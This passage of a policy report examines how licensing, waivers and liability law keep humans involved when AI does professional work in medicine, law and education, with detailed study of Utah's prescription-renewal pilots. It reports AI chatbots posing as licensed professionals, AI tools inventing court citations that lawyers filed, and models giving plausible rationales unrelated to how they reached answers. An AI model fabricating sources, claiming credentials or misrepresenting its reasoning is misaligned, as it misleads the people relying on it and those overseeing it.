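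The company replies that its characters are fictional and that the platform carries disclaimers. But in many states, using a protected title or claiming to be authorised to practise can by itself break the law, which makes Emilie an unusually easy case for regulators. If a chatbot asked the same questions and suggested the same diagnosis without claiming any credentials, a board would have to prove that the exchange itself was medical practice, and the company would answer that it had supplied general information.

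California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, separately targets chatbots that pose as licensed health professionals. AB 1979 adds little for chatbots offered directly to consumers, because its limits on clinical AI bind health organisations. A company that offers such a health chatbot counts as a healthcare provider under the amended confidentiality law, but expressly only for the purposes of that law. The company must protect what a user types about chest pain, but whether the chatbot's answer amounts to practising medicine still depends on the older licensing law.

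### Unauthorised practice of law

Each American state decides what only a lawyer may do. Almost every state reserves representing someone else in court. Most also reserve legal advice tailored to a particular person's situation, and many reserve drafting legal documents for others. State bars, attorneys general or courts enforce these rules, depending on the state, and unauthorised practice is a crime in most states. People may represent themselves, however, so a tenant who argues her own eviction case from a chatbot's script has not practised law without a licence. Some other countries reserve less. In England and Wales, anybody may give legal advice for money, and the law reserves only narrower activities, such as conducting litigation.

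In 1999, long before chatbots, a federal court in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in wills and contracts, was practising law. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that conspicuously states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. North Carolina chose a middle course for websites that sell legal documents. A lawyer licensed in the state must review each blank template once, but no one has to check how individual customers use it.

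DoNotPay, which marketed itself as a "robot lawyer", faced challenges under both licensing and consumer law. In early 2023 its founder dropped a plan to have AI dictate arguments to a defendant in traffic court after state bar officials warned of prosecution, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. The Federal Trade Commission later took action over the company's advertising, alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and the company paid $193,000. The commission could act on the advertising claims without deciding who may practise law.

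### Lawyers who use AI

Lawyers may use AI for almost anything if they remain responsible for the work. In July 2024, the American Bar Association set out their duties when using AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory because each state's highest court adopts its own conduct rules, which state authorities enforce. However, it applies model rules that most states follow closely.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand reasonably well what an AI tool can and cannot do. The duty of confidentiality requires them to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spent, so they cannot bill five hours for a contract that took one hour with AI. Supervising lawyers must set policies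 and train their staff.

The central rule is that a lawyer may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's judgement. Beyond that, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every one if they have already tested the tool by checking a smaller set by hand. This approach, selective review, is more flexible than most of the statutes in this section, but it relies on lawyers to judge how much checking is enough, and some lawyers in the citation cases judged this badly.

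### Sanctions for invented citations

Judges can punish AI errors in court papers without the bar's involvement. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first case to attract wide attention, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He said lawyers could properly use a reliable AI tool for help, but held that they must ensure their filings are accurate.

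Penalties have since grown. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were evidently not working, since there were so many similar cases to cite.

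The best count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and had passed 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Sanctions have not stopped this steep rise, but they may have reduced the share of AI-assisted filings that contain invented material. Far more lawyers and litigants use AI than in 2023, and judges and opponents now look for fake citations, so the count could rise even if that share fell. The share is unknown because no one knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors.

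Many of the cases also involve people without lawyers. A court can fine them or dismiss their claims, but they have no licence to lose, so professional discipline cannot deter them. The lawyers' cases are harder to explain, because checking whether a case exists takes a minute on a legal database and the other side has a strong reason to check. These lawyers seem mostly to have trusted the tool or a colleague, and a heavier fine does little to deter someone who does not realise there is anything to check. An AI summary that cites a real case but misstates its holding would take longer to catch, so presumably fewer of those errors reach Charlotin's database.

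### Human instructors and AI-led schools

Education has laws that require a human instructor, but they are narrow. California's AB 2370 applies to community colleges, which are two-year public colleges. When Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes introduced the bill in February 2024, it would have limited AI to a supporting role in course development, assessment and tutoring, and barred its use to replace faculty. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) shows that an April amendment replaced this language with text that does not mention AI. The amended text, as quoted by CalMatters, requires the instructor of record to be "a person who meets the minimum qualifications" for faculty.

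That wording ensures that a qualified human's name is attached to each course, but it does not specify how much of the teaching the person must do. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* notes that it does not restrict AI grading or tutoring. A college could apparently name one instructor of record for a course in which software explains the material, answers questions and marks the essays.

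The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* (HB 1859), which has applied since January 2026, directs community college boards to require that a qualified individual teach each course. A course may not use AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member, though faculty may use AI to augment their teaching. If a professor held one session a week, AI would no longer be the sole source, but the separate requirement that the faculty member "teaches" the course may demand more. The Act sets no penalty. Its sponsor, Representative Abdelnasser Rashid, hopes to extend the protection to other colleges and universities, according to the Illinois House Democrats' *Bill protecting higher education standards from AI passes the Illinois House* (2025).

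For younger pupils, the relevant rules are older ones on teacher certification and school approval. States generally require public schools to employ certified teachers, which keeps a human in charge of the classroom even though the rules do not mention AI. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, often have looser requirements, and most states do not require private schools to hire certified teachers. At Alpha School, a private chain, pupils study academic subjects on adaptive software for about two hours a day, while adults called "guides" motivate and supervise them. The chain needs no special permission to use this model in a state without certification rules for private schools.

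A school that wants public money needs the consent of an approving body, and these bodies have reached opposite decisions on the same model. Arizona's charter board narrowly approved Unbound Academy, an online charter school that uses the two-hour approach, in December 2024. Pennsylvania's education department refused its application the following month, saying that the AI teaching model was untested and the school had not shown how it would meet state academic standards. Pennsylvania also requires at least three-quarters of a charter school's professional staff to be certified, while Arizona's charter schools can mostly hire teachers without certification. Because approval is a decision about the whole school, made before it opens, it can block an AI-led school but does not ensure that a teacher judges any particular pupil's work.

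### How far the rules reach

Licensing has the widest reach in medicine, where it reserves a broad range of tasks to professionals in private clinics as well as public hospitals. Boards can discipline individuals, and some newer laws also bind the organisation that deploys the AI. Violations are hard to prove, however, because patients seldom know whether the doctor read the AI's report before signing it.

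The duties are easier to enforce in law, at least for work that ends up in court, because a judge and an opponent examine it. They have much less effect on advice given in an office or a contract that nobody disputes. Rules that reserve legal tasks to lawyers also don't cover people who act for themselves or, in Texas for example, software that carries a suitable disclaimer. In education, almost no tasks are reserved to professionals outside public schools. A company can sell AI tutoring to any parent, and a certified teacher is unlikely to lose a certificate for letting software plan a bad lesson.

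All three sets of rules miss people who use general-purpose chatbots at home. By some estimates, one in eight American teenagers and young adults turn to chatbots for mental health advice, the Los Angeles Times reports. A therapy law can stop a clinic from offering AI counselling, but the same client can still get it from a companion app with a small-print disclaimer. Because the law applies to the provider and not the client, it cannot guarantee that a human stays in the decision. Whether licensing also protects professionals from competition is a separate question about price and access.

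Some legislators want a common approach for all licensed professions. New Jersey's A4731, which has not passed either chamber, would have the state write a model AI policy for the professions its boards regulate, from medicine to engineering and accounting. Loring, Ramsden and Lee think a shared framework could set baselines for checking outputs, supervising staff and reporting incidents, but that each board would have to adapt them to its own profession. For example, checking citations is a clear duty for a litigator but has little relevance to a pharmacist.

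### Federal pressure on state laws

Licensing is governed by state law, and the federal government has been trying since December 2025 to restrain state regulation of AI. In Executive Order 14365, President Trump promised "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order set up the Justice Department's task force to challenge state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. In late September 2026, as Newsom considered that year's bills, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

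An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. States have legislated without waiting for the outcome, and Holland & Knight counts twenty that had enacted AI laws affecting healthcare by the middle of 2026.

The threat also varies by type of law. Laws that name AI, such as AB 1979 and Illinois's therapy act, are obvious targets. The Illinois act is especially vulnerable because it makes no exception for therapy chatbots cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, so a developer could argue that the state is blocking a product that federal regulators allow. California's vetoed SB 903 included such an exception. General licensing statutes are harder to attack as AI regulation because they applied to unqualified humans for a century before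 anyone applied them to software. AB 2370 is also harder to attack, because its sponsor gave up the explicit ban on AI and kept a rule about who may be an instructor. Rule 11 is a federal rule, so the campaign against state laws does not affect the sanctions that federal judges impose for invented citations.

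## Staged waivers and licences for AI systems

The licensing laws in California and Illinois do not adjust as AI improves. Even if software came to renew prescriptions more safely than doctors do, the law would reserve the task for doctors until a legislature changed it. A regulator can instead grant a staged waiver, which lets a company use AI for a reserved task while a professional approves every case. The regulator then relaxes the review as evidence accumulates. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer moves from acting as a gate to auditing a sample.

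Utah set up the first American office for granting such waivers when its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend particular rules for a particular AI product for a limited time, in any industry, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry has to join the agreement.

### The Doctronic agreement

The office's best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The parties signed it in October 2025, and Utah announced it in January 2026. It lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Many of these drugs treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and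 depression. Pharmacists can dispense the refills included in a prescription, but once those run out, normally only a licensed prescriber can renew it.

The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how the AI handles a prescription renewal. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name and reads the dose, then checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for anything more recent. If the records show a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or overdue lab tests, and checks the patient's other medicines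 for interactions. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

In Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, a Utah-licensed doctor checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the middle phase as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be much looser than the written terms.

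Press accounts also disagree about the figure of 250. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement requires 250 patients in total. The check for each class seems to be Doctronic's own policy, as Medical Economics (2026) describes it, so the company could presumably drop it without breaching the agreement. The difference is large because the drug list covers at least nine classes, from eye drops to blood thinners.

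In return, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to pursue Doctronic's doctors for unprofessional conduct merely because their names appear on renewals for patients they never dealt with. Both promises hold only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. They bind only the division, so an injured patient can still sue. The state or the company can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing, so it expired in October 2026 unless the state granted the single extension of up to a year that the agreement allows.

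The main terms require Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but do not set a minimum level of malpractice insurance. The company bought a policy that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Doctronic's terms of service, however, said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. State officials objected in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

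### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The AI may still make serious errors, but too rarely for any to have turned up. If it makes one in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that 250 independent cases contain none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/250, or 1.2%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works for any reasonably large sample without errors.

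Doctronic's review relaxes after 250 patients and again after 1,250. A later Utah pilot, for acne, relaxes review after 100 and 500.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate (95%) | Chance of this clean record if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.2% |

A system that makes a serious error in one case in 20 would almost certainly make several in 250 cases, so a clean record over that many is good evidence that the error rate is lower. It is only weak evidence that the rate is below one in 200. At 100,000 renewals a year, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases, far more than any of Utah's review periods covers.

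These bounds are optimistic because they assume that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 2.4%. The bounds also apply only to the mix of patients in the sample. If ten of the 250 take blood thinners and all ten renewals are sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The evidence applies to the version of the AI that doctors reviewed, so a substantial update should restart the count, at least in part.

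Monthly sampling is better at catching a deterioration in the AI's performance than at protecting individual patients. If an update led the AI to make a serious error in 1% of its 2,000 monthly renewals, a 5% sample would miss all 20 or so bad renewals more than a third of the time, and a 10% sample about one time in eight. A regulator would probably notice the problem within a few months, but no doctor would have looked at most of the bad renewals.

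### Results after five months

Utah published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026, while doctors were still checking every renewal in advance. The AI approved 72% of requests and sent the rest to a doctor, for example when the patient needed new lab work. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the approvals and wanted more information on the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% too cautious.

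Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which is the share of renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate after a second doctor reviewed the disputed approvals. In most of those disputes, the second doctor disagreed with the first doctor's request for more information. The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement, because second doctors apparently reviewed only the cases that had gone against the AI. They would presumably have objected to a few of the other cases if they had rechecked those too.

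Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, although the state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving its size, which is probably under 250 patients because the phase ends at that number. The results do suggest that the AI is not reckless. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot, and Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published scale of medical risk, rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found vulnerabilities, though officials judged that typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

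Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Officials said they were in no hurry. If the company did tune it, the cases already reviewed would have come from a more cautious system than the one patients were using.

The Doctronic agreement uses how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests, then more than 99% over the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, and Doctronic would fail it with an agreement rate of either 91% or 97%.

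That doesn't necessarily mean Doctronic's AI is worse. Its doctors often disagreed with one another about whether to ask for another test, so even a careful human prescriber might not reach 98% agreement. An agreement threshold also rewards rubber-stamping, because reviewers who approve everything produce perfect agreement. A regulator could guard against this by choosing the reviewers itself, or by having two doctors judge each case separately without seeing the AI's answer.

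### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and so is not routine paperwork. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could spend years on an outdated treatment.

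The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory. A doctor's approval of every renewal answers any worry about patients in April 2026, but the board was objecting to AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor, which the agreement allows from the 251st patient onwards. On that, the officials promised only that the AI would have to demonstrate consistent safety first.

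In its May memorandum, the office took the clinical argument more seriously. It accepted that a full medical record, with lab results and visit notes, is a better basis for renewing a drug than a list of past prescriptions, especially for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it noted that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's ideal. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency supply of some drugs without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video visit, and let them decline if they gave a reason.

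Officials argued that records matter less here because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring. This is inconsistent with the same memorandum's proposal to require lab results for three blood thinners and a diuretic on the list. The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The board did not get the suspension it sought, but its members' public criticism eventually led Utah to drop two drugs and set up a joint working group with the board.

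### Acne and other pilots

Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when Nolla Health's AI began issuing new prescriptions for acne. Diagnosing a patient and choosing a drug require more judgement than renewing a prescription, but the possible harm is smaller because the AI can choose only from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes, among others, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

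The review periods are shorter than Doctronic's. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. If the first 100 patients had no serious errors, the serious-error rate could still be as high as 3%. That rate is tolerable if the worst likely outcome is a rash, but it would not be for blood thinners. A sensible regulator would therefore base the length of full review on how much harm an error could do, which Utah has done only roughly.

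Nolla met the medical board before the state approved the pilot, and the board chose the physician who will oversee the reviews. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, but after the first 100 patients no clinician sees it before it goes out.

The state announced two other pilots on the same day. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will use AI to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is a better safeguard than a patient count alone, because someone has to review the evidence and decide.

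### Licensing the AI itself

Utah negotiates each agreement separately, and its waivers have no force in Nevada. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes a general system that would license clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. It argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designed its approval process for software with one narrow job, such as flagging a suspicious lung scan, and that a generative model with many uses does not fit that process.

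Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises the scheme. An AI system would first pass technical tests for each function it performs, the equivalent of a doctor's board exams. It would then work under supervision at accredited health systems, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency. The licence would specify what the AI may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy, so a system might be allowed to interpret certain images alone but need a clinician's approval for treatment plans. Each hospital would decide which licensed functions to allow. The developer would rerun updated tests every year.

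A licensing board could put an AI system on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and it would keep a public list of disciplined models. Ideally this would be a new federal board, but the proposal also allows for the FDA to keep its premarket role and for state medical boards to handle discipline.

The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the AI has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function, and liability would shift to the developer when the AI works more independently on lower-risk tasks. The principle is sensible, but it gives developers a reason to prefer the restricted licence, under which a clinician's signature moves liability for errors to the clinician and the institution. That would recreate Elish's moral crumple zone unless the clinician had enough time and information to catch the errors.

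The comparison with doctors has other weaknesses. A regulator can learn less from exam results about software than about a human candidate, who has also spent years treating patients under supervision. Cybernews reports that in 2025 the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said AI models excelled at medical board exams but still struggled with the back-and-forth of a doctor's visit. Newer models may well do better at such conversations, which the proposed residency would test, but passing the exam would not settle the question. A company can also replace a model overnight, whereas doctors change slowly. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Annual retesting would leave months in which nobody had examined the current version.

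Scale also makes discipline harder. Suspending one doctor means a few thousand patients have to find another, but suspending an AI that renews prescriptions for a million people could interrupt treatment for all of them at once, so a board might hesitate to do it. The threat of losing a licence cannot make software more careful, so any deterrent has to work on the company through its revenue. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own. He said that if they do, they must meet the very high standards set for humans, which he doubts they can.

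### Federal law on drugs and devices

A Utah waiver does not change federal law, which requires a licensed practitioner's order for prescription drugs. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but a later administration could decide otherwise.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would remove the uncertainty. It would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner if the state has authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has cleared, approved or otherwise authorised the system. Bressman and colleagues correctly describe the bill as permitting AI to prescribe without human sign-off, though each state would still decide whether to allow it. The FDA condition is also stricter than Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which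 does not explicitly require FDA clearance. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Device law gives developers a commercial reason to keep a clinician involved. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device, provided the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify. A program that suggests a dose to a doctor and lists the guideline and lab results behind it may therefore reach hospitals without FDA review, but a program that set the dose itself could not use the exemption.

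The FDA widened this route in guidance issued in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions.

The exemption depends on what the clinician is able to check and does not require proof that anyone checks. California's AB 1979 has the same weakness, since a provider need only retain "the ability" to exercise judgement. Generative AI makes this worse because a language model can write a convincing rationale that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so even a doctor who reads the rationale carefully may not be checking the real basis for the answer.

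### Legal services

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised an AI-based law firm, Garfield AI, under its ordinary licensing rules. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small-claims courts. Its software drafts the demand letters and court documents, and the client has to approve each step. The software may not propose case law, which removes the main source of invented citations. Named solicitors are responsible for the firm's work, and it must carry the same insurance as other firms. Its co-founder Philip Young, a former litigator, planned to check every output at first and later check only a sample.

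This resembles Utah's staged approach, except that no regulator had to waive a rule and the software holds no licence. If the software makes a mistake, the client can complain about the law firm in the usual way. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard, because a shopkeeper chasing an unpaid invoice can confirm the amount but probably cannot tell whether the claim is legally sound.

Utah's separate scheme for legal services predates its AI office. In 2020, the state's Supreme Court opened a "sandbox" in which approved businesses could offer legal services that the ordinary rules forbade, including services from non-lawyers or software. The court planned a two-year trial and later extended it to seven years. Businesses with riskier models have to report more often. Most participants have employed lawyers under new forms of ownership, so the sandbox has produced less evidence than its rules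 would suggest about software that gives advice alone. It also relies heavily on complaints to detect harm, and a client who never learns of a missed defence won't complain. Doctronic's pilot is better designed in this respect because doctors review the decisions directly.

### Education

Education has no close counterpart, mainly because the law reserves few teaching tasks for professionals, so there is little to waive. Utah's AI office could grant a school a waiver because its powers cover every industry, but its published pilots are mostly in health care.

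Charter schools come closest to a staged licence. A board grants a charter for a fixed number of years and can refuse to renew it if results are poor, so Arizona's approval of Unbound Academy is in effect a trial. But the board judges the school's overall results and does not require teachers to check the software's decisions about individual pupils. In Texas, people check a share of the computer-marked written answers in state tests, and the software sends them the answers it scored with the least confidence. A school board could combine a trial period with human checks by having teachers re-mark every essay in the first term and a sample afterwards, with the size of the sample depending on how often they changed the software's mark.

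## Liability rules that keep a professional answerable

Utah's waiver for Doctronic left injured patients free to sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit can keep a human in a decision even where no statute requires one. A clinic that has to pay for the errors of unreviewed software has a reason to hire a reviewer if the errors prevented would cost more than the reviewer. Having a competent reviewer also helps the clinic show in court that it took reasonable care. Legislators don't have to define "meaningful" review in advance, since a court decides after the harm whether the review was good enough.

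This works only if whoever decides on staffing also bears the cost of errors, which current law does not guarantee.

### The Learned Hand test

A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. American lawyers often explain "reasonable" with a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it makes more sense to compare B with the expected harm the precaution would prevent.

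Suppose a hospital's AI misses a serious finding on one chest X-ray in 1,000, and each miss costs a patient $100,000 on average. Without review, the expected loss is $100 per image. A radiologist who rechecks every image costs $15 per image and catches half of the misses, which prevents $50 of expected harm per image. Because the check costs less than the harm it prevents, a hospital that skips it is negligent. If a later version of the AI misses a serious finding on only one X-ray in 10,000, the same check prevents $5 of harm for $15, and the hospital can reasonably stop checking. Both calculations leave out the harm done when a radiologist wrongly overrides the AI, which would weaken the case for review. The duty to keep a reviewer can therefore lapse as the AI improves, whereas a requirement in a licensing statute lasts until the law is amended.

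The hospital could also pay someone $2 an image to sign without looking. If a court accepted the signature as proof of reasonable care, the hospital would avoid paying for $50 of preventable harm per image, and patients would be no safer. Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay whether or not it was careless, removes that incentive because the hospital would still have to pay for the harm.

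The test gives odd results when the AI can detect things the reviewer cannot. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from pixel patterns invisible to doctors, and says the burden of checking its output approaches infinity. It seems simpler to say that the check prevents no harm, so it would not be worth doing even if the reviewer were free.

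Juries in malpractice cases seldom see such arithmetic. They hear experts describe what competent doctors do, so professional custom largely sets the standard of care. As long as most radiologists read every image, a hospital that stopped doing so would struggle to find an expert to defend it, even with favourable numbers. Custom is not always a defence, though. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for lost barges because the tugs lacked working radios, which few operators then supplied. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that courts could eventually treat failure to adopt new tools as harmful. A doctor might then be negligent for working without AI, but could still lawfully disagree with it where a reasonable doctor might have done the same.

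### Suing the hospital or the developer

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its staff's negligence at work. If a hospital's radiologist signs a bad report without reading it, the patient can sue the hospital as well as the radiologist. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal personality. An employer can still be liable for staff who use AI carelessly, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*.

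A hospital that replaces its radiologist with software therefore closes off one kind of claim. The patient would have to prove that the hospital was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the product, and the hospital holds most of the evidence. Michelle Mello, whose work on Utah's pilot appeared earlier, suspects that this already affects who gets sued. According to Stanford HAI, she thinks tools with a person in the loop may bring hospitals and clinicians more liability, because the error may be connected to how that person used the tool. An opaque model that performs badly may also attract fewer lawsuits than a better, more transparent one, since lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. If Mello is right, ordinary liability law sometimes gives hospitals a reason to remove human reviewers.

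Patients can also sue the developer. American courts have often treated software as a service, so the patient has to prove negligence, although in *Lowe v. Cerner*, which the Stanford brief discusses, the court let a claim over defective care-management software go ahead. Even then, the patient has to establish how the developer, data suppliers, hospital and doctor each contributed to the harm. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a guide from the law firm Hogan Lovells, recommends making clear in marketing and training that an AI tool is only an adjunct. A developer can follow this advice, and so put a human in the loop on paper, even if the buyer has no clinician with time to check the tool's output.

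### The moral crumple zone

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the firms behind the system. Htin's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment.

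Htin argues that the driver's inattention was predictable, because people who passively watch a mostly reliable machine stop paying attention. Social workers who use risk scores are in a similar position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child dies, and for the bias if they follow a biased score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the argument to someone who approves three hundred AI proposals a day. It treats the approvals as evidence that the firm designed its oversight badly, and holds that the firm remains accountable for the outcome. This is a view of what courts should decide, and as of October 2026 no court had divided responsibility between a firm that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

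The standard argument for holding professionals liable is that someone must be answerable. If the hospital can blame the developer and the developer can blame the data supplier, the patient may get nothing. A named doctor also has a reason to refuse to sign a report they don't understand, because their licence is at stake. Professionals accept this responsibility in return for their fees and authority. Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI could have checked them in minutes, so it is hard to see them as victims of the software.

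The reply is convincing when the professional could realistically have prevented the harm. Htin borrows the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. That is the lawyer for an invented citation, the developer for an error in a pattern that no radiologist can see, and probably the manager if the reviewer had thirty seconds per file. Htin would therefore hold a deployer negligent for putting a person in the loop without designing the job for human abilities. For example, a court might have judges record their own reasons before seeing a risk score. For harm that nobody can explain, a developer would be presumed negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard. Texas already has a similar safe harbour for developers who comply with a national risk-management framework. Such a rule could reward good paperwork,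 much as a signature can in the X-ray example.

### Four proposals for dividing the cost

Suppose a dosing program recommends ten times the right amount of a drug, a doctor approves it, and the patient is injured. Legislators have proposed very different rules for who should pay.

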